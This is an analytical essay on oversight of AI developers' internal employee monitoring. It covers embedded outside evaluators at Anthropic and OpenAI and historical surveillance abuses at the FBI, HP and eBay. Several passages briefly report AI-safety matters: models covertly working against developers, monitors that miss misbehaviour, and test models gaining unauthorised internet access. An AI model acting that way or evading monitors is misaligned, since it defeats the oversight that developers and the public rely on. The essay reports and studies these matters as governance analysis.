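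This supports a narrower complaint than critics usually make. A complicated rule with serious penalties led officials to refuse things they could have done, but Levi's threshold for opening cases did not stop anybody from looking for Mihdhar. Nobody can know whether more investigators would have found him in time.

A developer could make the same mistake. An investigator who thinks someone is copying model weights should not have to spend hours finding out whether she may read his messages. American law lets the government begin emergency surveillance before a judge approves it, if the attorney general authorises it and applies to the court within seven days. A company could allow urgent searches on similar terms, with an outside reviewer examining each one within a few days.

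### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Frontier developers have recently begun giving outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, continuing internal access to judge the developers' safety claims. These assessors are the closest thing the industry has to an inspector general.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* sets out the main terms. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what belongs in them.

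Anthropic has compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke its authority. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors would have to withdraw over some relationships of this kind. But few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know each other.

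Money is less of a problem at METR than elsewhere. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment this autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic is paying its other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably survive losing the contract, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money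 would be better, and said it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four are studying models.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
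| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitors themselves |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

The evaluators' access to OpenAI is temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

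OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication and to remove confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for one assessor, Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its findings. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

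That last right is useful because readers can at least see where the company blocked an answer. The Justice Department's review of COINTELPRO did not warn readers about what the Bureau's summaries had left out.

Access to employees is a weaker part of the arrangement. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its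 relationships with the assessors.

By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a conclusion about the models or the safeguards (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies then sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but an observer would also learn which employees had been talking to the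 evaluators, and what about.

### What METR found behind the public version

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it got this wider access. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's February models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

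In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as the August report claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

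The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But even a careful reader of the public report would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

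METR wrote this review under older terms that were worse on paper, since they let Anthropic veto it or remove any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But the reviewers worked entirely from Anthropic's own report, so they had little chance of finding weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't written down.

METR had much more access for its November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data, and Anthropic could not veto the result. Yet *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. The two cases suggest that whether the company can veto a result matters less than how it uses its right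 to redact. They don't show that Anthropic became more secretive, because the November study's subject was more commercially sensitive than the October review's.

METR could still tell readers something they would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was just below two, but it called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

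Even preparing files for an outsider can help uncover incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic's first search for tests in which its models had gained unauthorised internet access covered about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the fourth in transcripts the search had missed, which they discovered while assembling material for METR.

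### A gap in every assessor's remit

No assessor's published remit covers the monitoring of staff, though some come close. Apollo is examining whether models misbehave while OpenAI's employees use them, and its access includes the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flag. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, and METR reviewed the part of the report that the appendix supports. But these assessors assess whether monitors catch dangerous models, and they have no mandate to ask whether a manager used the logs to look up a critic.

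Outside auditors also slightly increase the number of people who can see employees' prompts and give leak investigators a new group of contacts to watch. An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell Apollo about an improper search would have to hope she was on the approved list. Otherwise Apollo would have to involve OpenAI, and she might already have seen the company dismiss a colleague who had worked with METR.

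Extending the evaluators' remit to internal monitoring would be simple in principle. Amodei's September pledge gave them the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". If Anthropic published a commitment on when it searches employees' messages, evaluators could check whether the company kept it as part of the same job.

Auditing staff searches would in some ways be easier than the auditors' current work of assessing AI risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI risk is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. An auditor of staff searches has much simpler questions to answer: who ran the search, what reason they gave, and whether the messages they opened were related to that reason.

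METR is probably the wrong organisation to ask them, though. Its expertise is in models, and investigators may search for its conversations with employees. A privacy auditor or employment lawyer would know more about internal monitoring and have less at stake.

### Reviewing every search

The cheapest design would have an outside reviewer read every search of a named employee's data. Reviewing 1,000 searches a year at half an hour each would take 500 hours, roughly a third of one person's working time. Congress imposed much the same duty on the Justice Department for the FBI's searches under Section 702.

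The reviewer would have to count people as well as searches. An investigator who asks a model to find everyone who discussed a news story makes one search, but the model may read thousands of people's messages. Counting only searches would also understate the scale of what the FBI analyst did in looking up 19,000 donors.

A full review of the logs would miss anything investigators did outside the logged systems, such as pressing an employee to unlock her personal phone. Reviewers might also fail to question a bad rule. If the policy lets investigators search for anyone who has spoken to a journalist, a reviewer who only checks compliance will approve those searches.

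Employees could help write the rule. In a German company with a works council, a body elected by the staff, management generally needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. This gives the people being monitored a direct say in how it is done. But a council of ordinary employees may struggle to judge a threat from foreign intelligence, and it could not safely see the details of an open case.

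### An ombudsman, and how companies could ignore one

An ombudsman, an official who independently investigates complaints, could deal with conduct that breaks no rule. Government agencies have tried something similar. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who ran the civil rights office at the US Department of Homeland Security, examined these efforts in *Offices of Goodness* (2014). The title is her name for small offices that advise an agency on a value outside its main business, such as civil liberties, but usually cannot veto anything.

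Schlanger described two ways an internal oversight office can fail. Colleagues can ignore it, by leaving it out of meetings or asking its opinion after they have decided. Its staff can also come to share the agency's outlook, because they need their colleagues' goodwill to learn anything or have any influence. Guarding against one failure can make the other more likely. An official who objects to everything may stop being invited to meetings, while one who rarely objects will be included but change very little.

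Some arrangements make both failures less likely. The approval process can require the office's comments before a decision proceeds. The office can also investigate complaints on its own initiative, hire people who have worked for civil liberties groups, and report to Congress. A company could adopt equivalents of all of these for its ombudsman, replacing reports to Congress with a published annual report and direct access to independent directors.

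In a second article, *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015), Schlanger argued that lawyers' and compliance officers' focus on whether the law allows a programme can crowd out the question of whether the agency ought to run it. This is especially relevant to private employers in the United States, because the law allows them to search so much that an ombudsman whose job is to check legality would have little to object to.

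The company could also dismiss the ombudsman. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed nearly all the staff of the office Schlanger had run, and a spokesperson called it and two other oversight offices "internal adversaries". A board could protect an ombudsman from the chief executive by keeping the power of dismissal for itself, but a board's own power is limited. Stokel-Walker recounts that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors.

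### A statutory inspector

Congress or a state could instead create an inspector with a legal right to enter a developer's premises, read its original records and question its staff. The developer could not end the inspector's access or decide what to redact from the findings. An inspector could also compare developers, which would help show whether one looked up its critics unusually often.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on what governments could do for embedded evaluators. It is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent. Lawmakers who take it up could also have the evaluators check how AI developers treat employees' data, or give that job to a separate privacy inspector.

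A legal mandate does not guarantee that an inspector will stay in place. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law required. A few months later, the FBI closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which had helped check the FBI's searches under Section 702. A government hostile to an AI company, or too friendly with one, could likewise remove the company's inspector.

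The inspector would also make it easier for the government to obtain a large collection of private information about people who build, and often criticise, a powerful technology, which is the kind of information the FBI would once have wanted. The law could reduce that danger by letting the inspector read records only on the company's premises, and by forbidding the transfer of employees' names or messages to the police without a warrant, except to prevent immediate violence. It should also require the inspector to publish how many employees each company searched and how many of those searches were improper.

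## Whether other cases support the forecast

How much a developer should spend on auditing its investigators depends partly on how often internal monitoring goes badly wrong. COINTELPRO is no guide to that frequency, since people study it because it went wrong. Cases involving private companies are more useful, although most of the well-documented ones also ended badly.

### Why one bad case gives no probability

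Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, describes the same problem in political science. Researchers tried to explain fast economic growth by studying a few successful countries, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. These countries all repressed organised labour, so many researchers concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider range of developing countries for repression, including slow-growing ones, and found that the slow growers repressed labour just as often.

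Comparing cases within one group can also mislead. Differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in economic growth within East Asia, but only 7 per cent in the wider sample, where more repression went with slightly slower growth. A pattern across COINTELPRO's five programmes could likewise be peculiar to Hoover's FBI.

Suppose historians could examine 20 monitoring programmes, four of which had turned abusive. All four were secret, but so were 12 of the other 16. These numbers are invented.

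| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 4 | 12 | 16 | 25% |
| Open | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| All | 4 | 16 | 20 | 20% |

Learning that a programme is secret raises the chance of abuse only from 20 to 25 per cent. A historian who read only about the four abusive programmes might well blame secrecy, because all four were secret. None of the four open programmes turned abusive, but so few cases offer little reassurance. If secrecy made no difference, there would still be a 38 per cent chance that all four abusive programmes were secret.

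Secrecy could still make abuse more likely, even if it doesn't always lead to it. Sekhon draws this distinction in *Quality Meets Quantity*, in response to Geddes. She had criticised a well-known theory that foreign threats cause revolutions, pointing out that many threatened countries never had one. Sekhon replied that her own data supported a weaker version of the theory, in which threats raise the odds. Testing such a claim means comparing how often the outcome happens with and without the supposed cause, which requires including cases where the outcome didn't happen.

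Geddes's criticism of case studies still applies to any attempt to estimate how often monitoring turns abusive, although Seawright notes that other researchers have disputed it.

### How a company differs from the Bureau

A developer's weaker powers over people reduce the harm abuse can do, but probably reduce the chance of abuse much less. An investigator may find it easier to approve a questionable firing than a questionable arrest, because less seems to be at stake.

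The lack of constitutional limits on a company raises the predicted risk of abuse, but by less than one might expect, because the Bureau had those limits and ignored them. They mattered more afterwards, when the Senate used them to judge the Bureau and victims used them as grounds to sue.

Employees can resign, which makes abuse less likely. A developer that treats its researchers badly may lose them to a rival, and they are expensive to replace. Employees with unvested shares or a visa tied to their job are less free to leave. This restraint protects only staff, not protesters or journalists the company is watching.

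Developers' security teams are all far smaller than the Bureau, which also limits the harm they could do. But a small team has fewer people who might object, and a handful of people can do serious damage to a few targets.

On balance, the profit motive probably raises the risk of abuse for a company's critics and lowers it for everyone else. Monitoring costs money, and a scandal can drive away customers and staff, so a company has reasons for restraint that Hoover lacked. But leaks and hostile publicity also cost money, which gives the company a reason to target the people responsible.

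Passing findings to the police makes abuse more likely, because it combines a company's freedom to search with the government's power to punish. American courts generally let prosecutors use evidence that a private party found on its own initiative, even where the police would have needed a warrant. If the police ask for the search, courts usually treat it as a police search, and constitutional limits apply. When a developer is in regular contact with the FBI, it could be hard to tell which kind of search took place, even if the FBI never made a formal request. Still, a criminal case also puts the evidence before a judge, who may find it weaker than the company did.

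Taken together, these differences make a company's worst case much milder than the Bureau's. They give less reason to think that abuse is unlikely.

### The detectives who sold labour trouble

American employers had been paying private detectives to spy on their workers for decades when a Senate subcommittee, known as the La Follette Committee, began investigating in 1936. The detective agencies said they protected companies from theft, sabotage and radicals, but many employers used them to stop workers from organising.

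The committee counted 3,871 labour spies working between 1933 and 1937. General Motors spent almost $840,000 on labour detectives from 1934 to 1936. Pinkerton, the most famous agency, had agents in practically every union, some of whom held union office. The Spectator (1937), a British weekly, reported that one union local in Flint, Michigan, had shrunk from 26,000 members to 122. Spying may not have been the only reason, but members had good cause to fear that their employer would learn their names.

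The agencies had a commercial reason to keep finding trouble. In its next issue, The Spectator quoted detectives' sworn testimony to the committee about how they did this. An agency told one spy that his reports "would have to have more meat in them". Another detective said he told his spies to use their imagination when a client wanted more.

One agency offered a hosiery union official $150 a month to spy on his own union, and told him to demand higher wages and shorter hours at one company. Meanwhile, the agency was warning that company's managers of trouble at their mills and offering to deal with it. The official reported the approach to his union, and the scheme failed.

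Many of the spies were victims too. Agencies looked for workers who were short of money and told them that bankers or an insurance company wanted to know about conditions in the plant. A worker who later tried to stop found that the agency had kept his receipts and handwritten reports. A former agency officer said that more than 200 of the roughly 300 operatives in his records had been "hooked" this way. One popular union secretary lost his job after 17 years at a car factory, the last three as a spy.

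Publicity did more than new law to end the business of spying on unions. Pinkerton gave it up in 1937, while the Senate hearings were still going on. According to Time magazine, the senators spent four years and $200,000 on the inquiry before their bill reached the Senate floor. The bill never became law. A 1935 labour law already forbade employers to interfere with organising, but it had not stopped the spying by itself.

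Labour spying is a poor example of drift, because many employers wanted to weaken unions from the beginning. It is more useful as a warning about suppliers. Companies that sell insider-risk software or alerts about protests earn more when their customers are worried. No public evidence suggests that a supplier has invented a threat to an AI developer, but a developer that pays for threat reports should check some of them against what happened.

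### Hewlett-Packard's hunt for a leaker

The computer maker Hewlett-Packard spent more than a year in 2005 and 2006 trying to find out who was leaking boardroom discussions to reporters. The fullest account here is the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006). Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing, saw "nothing objectionable on its face" in looking for the leaker.

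The methods grew much more intrusive than the aim required. HP's investigators impersonated directors, employees and journalists to get their private phone records, a practice called "pretexting". They followed people and sent a reporter an email meant to carry hidden tracking software. They also discussed placing spies in newsrooms, perhaps as cleaners. Representative Diana DeGette said former FBI agents had sat in cars watching journalists.

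The company's chief ethics lawyer, Kevin Hunsaker, ran the inquiry day to day. He once asked HP's investigations manager whether obtaining the phone records was above board. The manager replied that it was "on the edge", and Hunsaker wrote back, "I shouldn't have asked." Joe Barton, who chaired the full committee, understood that HP had put a lawyer in charge so that legal privilege would protect the inquiry. If so, putting a lawyer in charge, which should have provided a check, also helped keep the inquiry secret.

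Much of this comes from politicians' opening statements, made before the witnesses testified. But the politicians were drawing on tens of thousands of documents, including HP's own emails.

HP used impersonation partly because it had no power to subpoena phone records. An AI developer looking for a leaker can already read the messages and prompts on its own systems, so it has less need to deceive anyone. But it would face a similar temptation if it wanted information from a personal phone or a private messaging app.

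The inquiry identified a director as a source. It was exposed because another director, the venture capitalist Tom Perkins, resigned in protest in May 2006. MIT Technology Review's *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007) reports that HP then broke disclosure rules in how it announced his departure. An engineer who objected would have had much less influence than Perkins, who was wealthy and well connected.

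HP's chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, lost her post that September. In October, California charged her and four others with felonies (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *State files charges in HP private investigation case*, 2006). HP later agreed to pay $14.5 million and change its governance (Reporters Committee, *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in ‘pretexting’ scandal*, 2006). A judge threw out every charge against Dunn. Parloff (2007), in *HP charges dismissed*, welcomed the decision and called the prosecution "ghoulish".

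HP's good reputation had given no warning of a problem. HP topped a January 2005 ranking of the companies most trusted for privacy in America, and in the summer of 2006 a House subcommittee invited it to explain its privacy practices.

### eBay's security team

In August 2019, members of eBay's security team set out to frighten a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, who published a newsletter for sellers on the site. Senior executives disliked the newsletter's tone and its readers' comments. The harassment grew out of messages between those executives and Jim Baugh, eBay's senior director of safety and security, according to *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts).

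Baugh and six others sent the couple a bloody pig mask, a funeral wreath, live insects and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. They posted advertisements inviting strangers to the couple's home for sex. Some of the team travelled to Natick to follow the couple and put a tracking device on their car.

The campaign lasted less than three weeks. The couple noticed the people following them and called the local police. Baugh lied to the police and to eBay's own investigators, and his team deleted evidence. A judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison, and six other former employees and contractors were convicted. eBay paid $3 million, the most the law allowed for the offences, and accepted an outside compliance monitor for three years.

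According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, eBay's chief executive, Devin Wenig, had told Baugh that he wanted the newsletter's author "taken down". Wenig denied knowing about the scheme, and his lawyers said he had meant only lawful action. That may be true, but an executive who complains to a security team about a critic risks the team treating the complaint as an order.

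eBay is the closest corporate parallel to COINTELPRO, because its staff tried to silence critics through anonymous intimidation. It also shows that abuse need not develop slowly. Rules that limit how a programme expands over several years would have done little to stop a campaign that began and ended in one month. Those convicted included two managers from a "Global Intelligence" team and an intelligence analyst, so people hired to assess threats had themselves become one.

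### Monitoring that seems to have stayed within bounds

Cases that ended without scandal are harder to find because they don't lead to Senate inquiries. Two industries have monitored their staff closely for decades without a known scandal on the scale of COINTELPRO.

American securities firms must keep their employees' business messages for years and review them for signs of misconduct, such as insider trading. Regulators inspect the firms and have fined many of them for letting staff do business on private messaging apps. The rules require a lot of monitoring, but they tie it to particular kinds of misconduct, and traders know that someone may read their messages.

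Nuclear power plants in the United States screen everyone who will work unescorted in protected areas. The screening includes background checks, a psychological assessment and random drug and alcohol tests, and supervisors watch for worrying changes in behaviour. Someone who is refused access can learn why and ask for an independent review. Workers have sometimes accused plants of using fitness checks to punish people who raised safety concerns.

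In both industries, employers monitor everyone in a particular job, under rules that an outside regulator wrote. HP and eBay started with people who had embarrassed the company and then looked for ways to act against them. This difference probably matters because a rule that applies to everyone in a role gives an executive less freedom to pick a target. Such a rule would also subject a developer's executives to the same checks as its engineers.

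Banking's good record also has a counterexample. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that an insider-threat team at JPMorgan had searched employees' emails, browsing and phone locations with little restraint, until senior executives discovered that it was watching them as well. That team resembled a developer's insider-risk programme much more closely than routine checks on traders do. The industry's good record may therefore apply only to the monitoring that regulators defined.

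The lack of a scandal is also weak evidence of good behaviour. In 1970, the year before it was exposed, COINTELPRO would have seemed to have stayed within bounds.

### How well people forecast by analogy

People often forecast by thinking of a similar case and assuming the same thing will happen again. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more careful method in which experts listed several similar cases, rated how closely each matched the situation, and said which possible outcome each implied. An administrator then turned the answers into a forecast.

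The experts were predicting decisions in eight conflicts. Their accuracy depended on the method and on what they knew:

| Method | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement, little better than chance | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

This supports using several cases instead of relying on COINTELPRO alone, but it does not justify much confidence, since the structured forecasts were still wrong more often than right. The experts' task was also easier than this one in one respect, because they chose from a set of possible decisions and did not have to estimate how often something rare would happen over many years.

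Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes related research in which experts were right in 28 per cent of their high-confidence forecasts and 41 per cent of their low-confidence ones. There were only 103 of these forecasts, so the gap may be partly chance. Even so, feeling certain that AI developers will repeat the Bureau's history is not evidence that they will.

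The method also depends heavily on who chooses the analogies. When Green and Armstrong later applied it to public alarm over global warming, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed" (*An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, 2013).

The available cases can't be used to estimate the probability of abuse, because nobody chose them by sampling monitoring programmes at random. Among COINTELPRO, the labour spies, HP, eBay, securities firms and nuclear plants, four of the six cases involved abuse, a rate of 67 per cent. Adding 14 uneventful programmes that nobody has written about would cut the rate to 20 per cent.

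### When a new use goes unnoticed

Legal scholars use "function creep" for something close to mission drift in data systems. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so people miss when the system has become something different. Calling the change function creep is a way to demand the debate that should have happened at that point.

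Searching employees' messages for a journalist's source fits this description well. The company already stores the messages and searches them for spies, so one more kind of search may seem too minor to discuss. The eBay campaign does not fit, because sending critics a pig mask is clearly not a small extension of corporate security.

According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, definitions like Koops's are wrong to treat creep as an exception. Creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, on this view, because one of their main features is that they adapt easily to new purposes. If that is right, a developer designing a log should assume that someone will later want it for something else, and should decide what to leave out at that stage rather than wait for a surprising new use.

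If this view is right, a developer will almost certainly reuse its monitoring data for new purposes. It doesn't follow that serious abuse is also likely, because few employees would object to some new purposes, such as using security logs to fix a software fault.

### Signs that would change the estimate

A warning sign is useful only if it is much more common in programmes that go wrong than in those that don't. Secrecy was a poor warning sign in the invented example, because most of the harmless programmes were secret too. If investigators had obtained outsiders' private records in two of the four abusive programmes and in one of the other 16, a programme with that sign would have a two in three chance of being abusive. Half of the abusive programmes would still lack the sign.

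The cases suggest some signs that outsiders could look for in court records, company reports, job advertisements and the accounts of former staff. Estimates of the size of each effect are judgements, because nobody has measured how common these signs are.

| Sign | Effect on the estimate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators use deception to get private records | Raises it greatly | HP did this, and ordinary security work rarely needs it |
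| An executive asks the security team to deal with a critic | Raises it greatly | eBay's campaign began this way |
| Investigators ask for employees' personal phones | Raises it somewhat | It goes beyond company systems, but may be justified in a serious case |
| The security team keeps growing after threats fall | Raises it somewhat | The Bureau and the detective agencies both needed new work |
| Advertisements list "activism" as a threat | Raises it slightly | The word is vague, but may be common in corporate security |
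| The same checks apply to executives and engineers | Lowers it somewhat | It is harder to single out a critic |
| A reviewer refuses a search the chief executive wanted, and keeps the job | Lowers it greatly | Nobody at HP stopped the inquiry |

Two of the signs that raise the estimate have already appeared. OpenAI asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and Anthropic listed activism among the threats it wanted a specialist to investigate. Neither is strong evidence by itself. There is no public example of a reviewer at either company refusing a search, but few employers would announce a refusal, so the lack of examples should change the estimate very little.

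The first audit of a monitoring programme will probably find more violations than anyone had reported before, as later reviews of the FBI's database searches did. If AI developers ever publish figures on improper searches, a company that reports 30 in its first year may be better run than one that reports none. It would be more worrying if the number stayed at 30 the next year, or if the company stopped publishing it.
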